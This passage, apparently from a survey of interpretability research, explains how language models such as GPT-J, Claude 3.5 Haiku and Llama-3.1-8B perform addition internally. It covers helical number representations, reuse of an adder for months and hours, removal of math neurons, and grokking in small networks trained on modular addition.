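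$$h_a \approx C\,\big[a,\ \cos\theta_2(a),\ \sin\theta_2(a),\ \ldots,\ \cos\theta_{100}(a),\ \sin\theta_{100}(a)\big]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ converts these nine quantities into a vector the size of the stream. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, so the structure is called a generalised helix.

A helix could fit the activations well without GPT-J using it, so the researchers patched the fitted vector into the model in place of a real activation. At the best layer, patching in the real activation for the first number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix also did better than these alternatives on numbers left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before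 fitting the helix, it had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did roughly as much damage as removing the whole activation.

GPT-J probably uses other structure besides the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, because the helix did worse than the nine most variable directions on those tasks.

At the equals sign, a helix for the sum $a+b$ fits the residual stream well. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to this position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. This agrees well with earlier patching experiments by Stolfo and colleagues on the same model. Patching MLP blocks 14 to 18 had the largest effect when the two questions had different operands but the same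 answer, while blocks 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the answers differed.

Single neurons fit the pattern less completely. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with about 1% of its neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these active neurons as a mixture of lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with values calculated from these descriptions preserved about 75% of the performance.

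A more serious gap is the rotation itself. The obvious way to add two angles uses the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

which requires multiplying coordinates of the two numbers. The researchers suspect that the model does something like this but could not isolate the step. They know what goes into blocks 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how the blocks get from one to the other.

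The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other models. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, even though Llama is by far the best of the three at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLP blocks, which multiply two signals together, explain the difference, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues needed tenfold amplification to shift Llama-3.1-8B's sums, which also suggests that the account fits this model less well.

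Language models may use circles to represent numbers because a straight line is too imprecise for addition. GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 lie close to a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding positions along that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

### 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

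Lindsey and colleagues traced 36+59 through the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digit. Features for the two final digits feed a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds one for sums ending in 5.

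The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it only has to be close. The closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The middle step on each path is a small lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for having one. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. If one input depends on $a$ and another on $b$, the total is $f(a)+g(b)$. Suppose a neuron is meant to detect sums of 5 and so fires on 1+4 and 2+3. Since

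$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

at least one total on the right must also be high enough, and the neuron wrongly fires on 1+3 or 2+4. A network of such neurons therefore can't go straight from two separate numbers to a general feature of their sum. It needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for the particular combination of 6 and 9.

Neither path needs the carrying step used in column addition. The rough path in Haiku estimates the sum of the two full numbers, so the estimate already includes the ten from 6+9.

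Haiku described its method differently. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before. The description is right that the model looks up 6+9 but apparently wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own circuits.

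The evidence against a carry isn't conclusive. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the answer changed to 98, which is also consistent with column addition because 9+9 produces a carry. A better test would replace 6+9 with a pair that produces no carry, such as 1+2. Column addition would then give 83, while the two paths would probably give 93. The stronger evidence is that suppressing the last-digit features in Haiku left the "near 92" features mostly intact, so the estimate does not seem to depend on a carry from the last digit. But the features come from an imperfect imitation of Haiku, which could have missed a carry that Haiku uses in addition to the two paths.

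### Why wrong answers are often off by ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that when GPT-J answered a two-digit sum with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The circles would make such errors likely, since 85 and 105 have nearly the same total score as 95. The two paths in Haiku have the same weakness. If the rough estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

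Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low. If that were the cause, these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. Forgotten carries also can't explain answers that are 10 too high. The researchers trace the errors to the final step, in which GPT-J converts the sum's helix into scores for answers. The scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why these answers are more often too low than too high.

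Zhou and colleagues found similar errors when they tested five models on addition. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of those from Phi-2 (a model with 2.7 billion parameters), 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2, and all of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers suggest that the closed models from Google and OpenAI use Fourier features too. But they could only observe those models' outputs, and a model that added column by column and sometimes got the tens digit wrong would make the same errors.

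### How far the accounts conflict

The two accounts often describe the same neuron. The rule "the sum ends in 5" is periodic, since it holds for 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a rule that covers a range of sums can resemble the crest of a long wave. Any pattern that repeats every ten whole numbers is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A network that stored last digits as ten unrelated labels would therefore show peaks at most of the periods that Zhou and colleagues found, even if it did not use rotation. It would also show an equally strong peak at 3.33, which is not among the main periods in either study of Fourier features, so the models probably don't use plain labels.

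Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but regard them as part of a wider set of rules. Some features in Haiku support this view, such as those for numbers that begin with a particular digit, which a few waves cannot describe well. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are independent or belong to one procedure. The helix for the sum suggests one procedure, because GPT-J first builds a representation of $a+b$ and then converts it into an answer. But the unexplained step in blocks 14 to 18 could consist of many small lookup tables like those in Haiku. In that case, "rotation" would correctly describe the step's result but not its mechanism.

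The accounts also disagree about attention. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention seemed to determine the last digit, whereas in GPT-J it mainly moves information and the MLP blocks do most of the computation. The models may differ, or attention in GPT-2-XL may pass on last digits that earlier MLP blocks have computed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five attention heads in GPT-J that do something similar, taking the sum from earlier MLP blocks and passing it towards the output. Zhou and colleagues' filter removes only waves visible in the answer scores, so it could miss a digit that an MLP block had stored in another form.

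On either account, the models store parts of sums rather than whole sums. Haiku uses each entry in its lookup tables for many sums, including ones that were not in its training data, because it can combine any last digit with any estimate.

This method doesn't automatically extend to longer numbers. In GPT-J, the representation changes abruptly at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit, so it needs further steps to assemble a number before it can use a helix. Haiku's two paths supply the last digit and a rough size, which are enough to identify a two-digit answer, but a six-digit answer also needs the exact digits in between.

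## One addition mechanism used for sums, months, hours and citations

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B also uses its addition mechanism to work out which month or weekday comes a given number of months or days after another, and what time it will be in a given number of hours. They found that all three tasks depend on a few neurons that the model also uses for plain sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 around layer 18 of 32, and converts this to February only in later layers.

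### Why a circle of twelve was the natural guess

Months repeat every twelve, so a network could place them 30° apart on a circle and add months by rotating. With January at 30°, August is at 240°. Adding six months adds 180°, giving 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of February. Earlier research found that language models represent months and weekdays as circles, and that small transformers trained only on arithmetic with remainders learn to compute with such circles. Feucht and colleagues also found a month circle in Llama, where the month's name appears in the prompt.

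Rotation and ordinary addition lead to different predictions.

| What to look at | If the model rotates around twelve months | If it adds ordinary numbers first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that run past December | No harder than others | Harder, because 14 still has to become 2 |
| Internal state for totals of 9 and 21 | The same, since both mean September | Different |
| A month circle at the last position | Present when the model combines its inputs | Present only later |

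The evidence favoured ordinary addition on all three points. Llama answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when it was higher. This alone would be weak evidence, because questions with large totals may also be rarer in the training data. But the answer begins to emerge at the last position at layer 18, and the researchers' probes could not reliably find a month circle there until layers 22 to 25. The researchers used patching to test the remaining prediction, about totals of 9 and 21.

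### Moving a sum into a month question

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the directions that carry each quantity at the last token position. They trained it separately for each task, on prompts that the model answered correctly. The scores below are the share of held-out swaps that produced the predicted answer when made just before or just after the MLP block in layer 18.

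| Task | Starting month, day, hour or number (before) | Amount added (before) | Answer (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper describes the scores before the block as above 95% for months, weekdays and hours, although two of the six are slightly lower. After the block, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, so the model seems to combine the month with the number of months in this block. In plain sums, the two numbers were harder to patch separately, possibly because the model had already partly merged them by this stage.

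Similar timing doesn't prove that the tasks share an adder, because two separate adders could sit in the same layer. For a stronger test, the researchers patched the state for "6+8=" into a month question, changing only the directions they had found for the two tasks. For months, that is at most 24 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. If the model uses ordinary sums to answer month questions, it should now answer February (14 wraps around to month 2), whatever the question was. On all three calendar and clock tasks, the model gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases. For months, it did so about as often as it answers unaltered questions correctly.

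Patching in the other direction reveals the sum inside a month question. When the researchers patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, they expected the answer 14 (6 + 8). The predicted sum appeared in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model never represents hundreds for months because those totals are always small. The patch never raised the probability of a month. It also produced different numbers for totals such as 9 and 21, which would be the same if the model counted in a circle of twelve.

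These results are more convincing than a high score on one task, because the researchers trained the directions for each task separately, and the training did not reward directions for working on other tasks.

For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching into a plain sum still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, Llama added correctly but failed to convert the total to the right month (here June).

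Weekdays fit less neatly. When the researchers patched from weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiments, they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0, and so Monday as 2. They suspect the model has no settled numbering because weekdays have no standard one, but they don't claim to understand how it numbers them.

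### Steering months with probes trained on sums

If months and sums share a representation, directions learned from sums alone should also control answers about months. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the total's position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes' directions to change the total in month, weekday and hour questions.

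For "four months after March", the total is 7, and changing it to 6 should turn July into June. On the circle with period 2, this means moving the point from 180° to 0°. On the circle with period 5, it moves from 144° to 72°, and on the one with period 10, from 252° to 216°. If the original point is at distance $r_T$ from the centre of the circle with period $T$, the new coordinates for a target total $n'$ are

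$$\alpha\, r_T\,\big(\cos\theta_T(n'),\ \sin\theta_T(n')\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the point would keep its natural distance from the centre, but the researchers used $\alpha = 10$. Averaged over all questions, steering clearly moved the outputs to the intended month, weekday or hour, but it was less reliable on single questions. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

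A tenfold increase pushes the activations far outside their normal range, so it shows that later layers can respond to these directions, but not that the directions determine the answer at their natural strength. In Goodfire's post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Feucht and colleagues call their own account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patches between tasks are better evidence of sharing because they copied activations at the strength the model produced.

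### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers next looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP block that write to the directions carrying the sum. For a neuron with output vector $d$ and directions $R$ found by DAS, they calculated

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the neuron writes only to those directions and 0 if it writes nothing to them. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for plain sums, about 0.2% of the block. For hours, 26 neurons passed, for months 16 and for weekdays 15. All but one of these were among the 28.

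They then zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the block.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 zeroed | All others in the block zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |

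Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on plain sums by 70 points, while zeroing the roughly 14,000 others lowered it by 8. General damage from zeroing can't explain this difference. Most of the extra errors after zeroing the larger group came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods. The other 31 layers stayed intact throughout, so the 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for this block's part of addition, but not for addition as a whole.

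Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, although Llama answered some versions badly even with them intact. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right only 19% of the time, and zeroing the neurons reduced that to 13%.

The 28 neurons form groups by period. A neuron in the period-10 group responds in the same way to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, because its response depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being added. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, and its neurons together move the point on that circle to the position of the sum. For 8 + 6, the remainders are 0 + 0 = 0 on the period-2 circle, 3 + 1 = 4 on the period-5 circle, and 8 + 6 = 14, or 4, on the period-10 circle.

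Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers zeroed only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. This supports the idea that circles with short periods refine the approximate estimate given by circles with long periods.

Some of the neurons also suggest how Llama does the multiplication that rotation requires. Each neuron in its gated MLP blocks multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one neuron from the period-5 group, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large for six hours after 15:00, which meets both conditions.

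About 17 of the 28 neurons split the work this way on months, weekdays and hours. For plain sums, the simplest task, every neuron mixes both numbers in both readings, so the multiplication is harder to follow.

This is much better evidence of reuse than a count of shared components. The same neurons respond in similar ways across tasks, removing them damages all four tasks, and copying a sum from one task into another has the predicted effect. Packing unrelated features into the same neurons would not produce this pattern. But the study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, a step where many of the errors on month questions seem to arise.

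### Training the circles instead of the answers

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer month questions better if its circles were more regular. They extended the test to questions with totals of up to 96, and the model got 36.3% of these right. They then trained two versions of a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, on questions with totals of up to 24.

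The first version learned in the usual way, from the right answers, and raised accuracy on the full set to 71.9%. The second was trained to match ideal circles at layer 18, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, for the starting month and the number of months to add. This training moved the average activation for each number closer to its ideal position and raised accuracy to 73.3%, without any training signal from the model's answers.

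Both versions made the model's base-10 circles more regular and had little effect on circles with other periods. This supports a connection between these circles and how the model answers month questions. But when the researchers copied the improved positions on the supervised circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most changed directions recovered most of the improvement. Training the circles must therefore have changed something else that the model uses to answer these questions.

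One possible reason is that the original circles were often good enough. The earlier patches showed that many wrong answers followed a correct sum, so sharper inputs would not help in those cases unless the later conversion into a month also improved.

### Addition inside a citation

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, addition features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues traced a feature in 36+59 that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, then looked for other passages that activated it.

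One example was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a spreadsheet whose costs rose from $17,940 to $26,880 and then to $35,820. In whole thousands, the last step is roughly 26 + 9 = 35.

A third passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token was its year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960 and published one volume a year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Haiku could plausibly have memorised this year, since the same volume and year appear together in many reference lists. To test whether it was adding, the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" features with ones for two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

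Haiku therefore seems to compute at least the last digit of the year, even though it could have retrieved the whole citation. The evidence from the other two passages is weaker, because the feature was active there but the researchers report no similar swap. They also do not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the founding year to add to.

Reusing an adder also requires the model to send the result to the right place. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku has to use 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9 as an answer by default. When the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use 9 in the next step. Haiku's addition features can therefore contribute to different kinds of output, just as Llama's sums can lead to a number or a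 month.

### Removing arithmetic while keeping fluent text

If arithmetic has its own neurons or weights, it should be possible to remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried this with single weights in five models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, three Llama models and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each weight by its size and the strength of the signal it receives:

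$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j\rVert$ measures the strength of its input across a text. They added up these scores over 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and did the same for a test of reading comprehension (RACE) or general knowledge (MMLU). They then set the highest-scoring weights for mathematics to zero, except those that also scored highly on the other test.

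This eliminated the models' performance on GSM8K. Scores on reading and general knowledge fell about as much as they did when the researchers removed an equal number of random weights. When the researchers skipped the subtraction and removed all the high-scoring weights for mathematics, the models lost their other abilities too. The weights that matter most for mathematics therefore include many that the models need for other abilities.

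Christ and colleagues also enlarged the selected weights, by 10% in the smaller models and 1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on GSM8K rose by 4% to 17%, with no meaningful loss on the other tests. This adds useful evidence, since damaging an ability is much easier than improving it. However, enlarging random weights sometimes helped too. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for "high-scoring" and reported the best one for each comparison, which makes the separation look cleaner than it would with a cut-off chosen in advance.

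A model can lose accuracy on GSM8K without losing the ability to do arithmetic. It also has to understand a story, plan several steps and write them out, and a failure at any stage gives a wrong answer. The other two tests are multiple-choice, so damage to a model's ability to write long, coherent answers could lower its GSM8K score far more than the other two scores, even if it could still complete "36+59=".

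Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used shorter tasks and larger models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution patching to identify the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. They then ran the other 45 tasks, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on a matched prompt that had a different answer.

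| Neurons taken from a task in | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing a neuron's value with one from a matched prompt can hide its general functions, making it look more specialised than it is, but Han and colleagues got similar results when they used averages or zeros instead.

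Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so neurons could form groups because of shared words rather than shared reasoning. To test this, the researchers analysed GPT-2, which can process the vocabulary but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons formed a separate group for language, but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning.

These results extend Li and Subramani's finding about how specific neurons are to much larger models. But the formal reasoning domain includes logic and computer code as well as arithmetic, so its neurons are not simply arithmetic neurons. The language tasks were choices about grammar, word forms and word meanings, so a small drop on them shows that the model kept its grammar but is only indirect evidence that it still wrote fluently.

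In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi et al. (2024) tested the opposite removal. They borrowed a method from neuroscience that finds language areas in the brain by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of invented words. In each of 18 language models, they selected the units whose responses differed most between the two. After they removed the top 1%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with a meaningless repetition of "of An O". When they removed the same number of random units instead, it completed the sentence correctly.

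The same approach found specialised units for reasoning in only a few of the models. One likely reason is that it selects units by how strongly they respond, while Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Removing language units is also a weak test of whether arithmetic survives, because a model that produces gibberish can't reliably state a sum even if it still computes one.

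These experiments suggest that researchers can greatly weaken a model's mathematical ability while preserving most of its performance on language tests. They probably can't separate the two completely, because ordinary text sometimes requires addition. Zeroing Llama's 28 neurons reduced its accuracy on months as well as sums, and changing one addition feature in Haiku changed the year in a citation. A model without its addition mechanism could still write a grammatical reference list but get the dates wrong, and tests of reading comprehension and grammar would rarely reveal such errors.

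## Memorising and computing inside one network: controlled experiments

Researchers rarely know which answers a model trained on web text had to memorise, but with a small network they can decide this in advance. They can withhold most of the possible questions from training, so that the network can answer the withheld ones reliably only by computing. They can also put random wrong answers into the training data, which the network can reproduce only by memorising them.

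### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero throughout training.

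The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised its training data. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Power and colleagues, who first reported such a delay in 2022, named it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then recovered the final algorithm from the weights. The network places each number on five circles, much as larger language models do. On the circle with frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next turns the point by an angle of

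$$w_k = 360^\circ \times \frac{k}{113}$$

and the five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output weights then score each candidate answer $c$ using the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For any given candidate, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so fixed weights can do this last step. As with the circles for 36+59, one circle alone may barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones, so the network adds the scores from all five. With equal weights, the scores for 100 + 50 look like this:

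| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the first circle, 45 is almost tied with 37, because eight steps of 44.6° make nearly a full turn. On the second circle, the two are on opposite sides. The highest-scoring wrong candidate is 53, with about half the score of the correct answer.

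A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines to the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. This account is much more complete than any for GPT-J, where the step that combines the two angles is still unexplained.

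### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They defined two measures, each of which edits the network's output scores before calculating the loss.

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to answer by itself.
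- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else, and the researchers measured it on the training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit even for pairs it has memorised.

Excluded loss works because a memorised table should not be periodic. Its contribution spreads over all frequencies, so removing five should barely affect it.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
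|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss shows that the network was gradually switching to the general circuit for the training pairs. Test accuracy probably stayed low because the memorised part still added large wrong scores on pairs the network had never seen. It rose once weight decay had removed most of that part. For thousands of epochs, the network used a mixture of both methods to answer training pairs.

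Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are specific to this task, don't predict when test accuracy will jump, and can't be calculated without knowing the final frequencies.

An analysis in the wrong terms can miss the algorithm. In networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, earlier studies found waves of every frequency and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that such a network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is equivalent to $3^2$ and 6 to $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is equivalent to $3^{2+3}$, or $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent revealed a few clear frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

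### Why training discards the memorised answers

A network that already gets every training pair right might seem to have no reason to change. But its loss can still fall, because raising the score of a correct answer makes the network more confident. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

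where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Training then strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight per pair, while the general circuit needs 1,000 units for the same confidence, however many pairs there are. Memorising then needs half as much squared weight as the general circuit for 500 pairs, and four times as much for 4,000. The two need the same amount at 1,000 pairs, the critical dataset size in this example.

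The delay occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and another that was correct only on the training inputs. Training could adjust only the strength of each table. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. The test loss fell immediately when both tables were learned at the same speed, and it never fell when the general table was less efficient.

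They then tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

The first prediction was that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. To isolate memorising, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which no rule fits. To isolate the general circuit, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric part. The prediction held on average, but efficiency varied considerably with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than general ones.

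The account also predicts that grokking can reverse, which the researchers called ungrokking. When they took a network that had learned to add and trained it further on a small subset of the same pairs, test accuracy fell almost to zero if the subset was smaller than roughly the critical size. The network lost a method that still worked for all its training data, even though it saw no new or incorrect examples.

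The experiments also supported a third prediction, that the strength of the weight decay would not affect how much the network forgets, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

Finally, near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. In at least six, test accuracy rose partway long after the network had fitted the training data, reaching 83% in one case. This result supports the theory less strongly than the other three, because the theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

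The main gap in the account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. The evidence on how much weight decay matters is mixed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with a standard optimiser on addition modulo 31 grokked in every run that used weight decay and fitted the training data. Without weight decay, none grokked within 15,000 epochs. But *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites work in which a network grokked while its weights were growing, which is hard to explain by a bias towards small weights.

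In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the interpretability researchers Kaarel and Dmitry disagree partly about what "grokking" means. Dmitry uses the word for any jump in test accuracy, while Kaarel reserves it for a jump long after the network has fitted its training data. Dmitry calls it a myth that modular addition needs explicit regularisation such as weight decay. In most of the networks he had tried with Nina Rimsky, test accuracy jumped long before training accuracy passed 50%, so by Kaarel's definition those networks did not grok. They learned the general method without first memorising the whole training set, which suggests that the memorising stage is not necessary.

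Long training doesn't guarantee a transition either. *Too Big to Think* describes a network with 10.63 million parameters that trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It solved about 98% of problems of familiar kinds but none of the 40 withheld combinations of 5 and 7.

### The search for grokking in pretraining

Language models are pretrained on far more data than the networks in these experiments, and typically on most of it only about once. They therefore have no long period of repeated training on the same examples during which one method could replace another.

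In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a similar delay in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. The model memorised different texts at very different times, so it did not grok all at once. They then grouped the texts by when they were memorised and paired each group with similar benchmark questions. In the mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions improved well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, a pattern they call local grokking.

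OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks in each layer. After the loss levelled off, the model sent different texts along increasingly similar routes through these subnetworks. This is consistent with a move towards shared computation, but it doesn't show what the subnetworks compute.

A low loss is also a poor sign of memorisation in this setting. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a text can level off before the model has ever seen it, so the model must be predicting the text using what it learned from other text. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. They also object that Li and colleagues defined grokking without a held-out set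 of examples.

Muckatira and colleagues came closer to the usual split between training and test sets. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, which might differ only in "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, their three 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others.

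This lag did not appear in random groups of the same sizes. But the researchers had narrowed 67 datasets to six in which they could measure a delay, and then dropped one because it showed none. Exposed phrases also probably contain more common words, which a random split doesn't control for. And since the split covers all 2,000 steps, some exposed phrases may have first appeared in training after the models had reached 80%. The lag is therefore evidence that familiar phrases become easier first, but it doesn't show that the models began with a memorised list and later replaced it with a grammatical rule.

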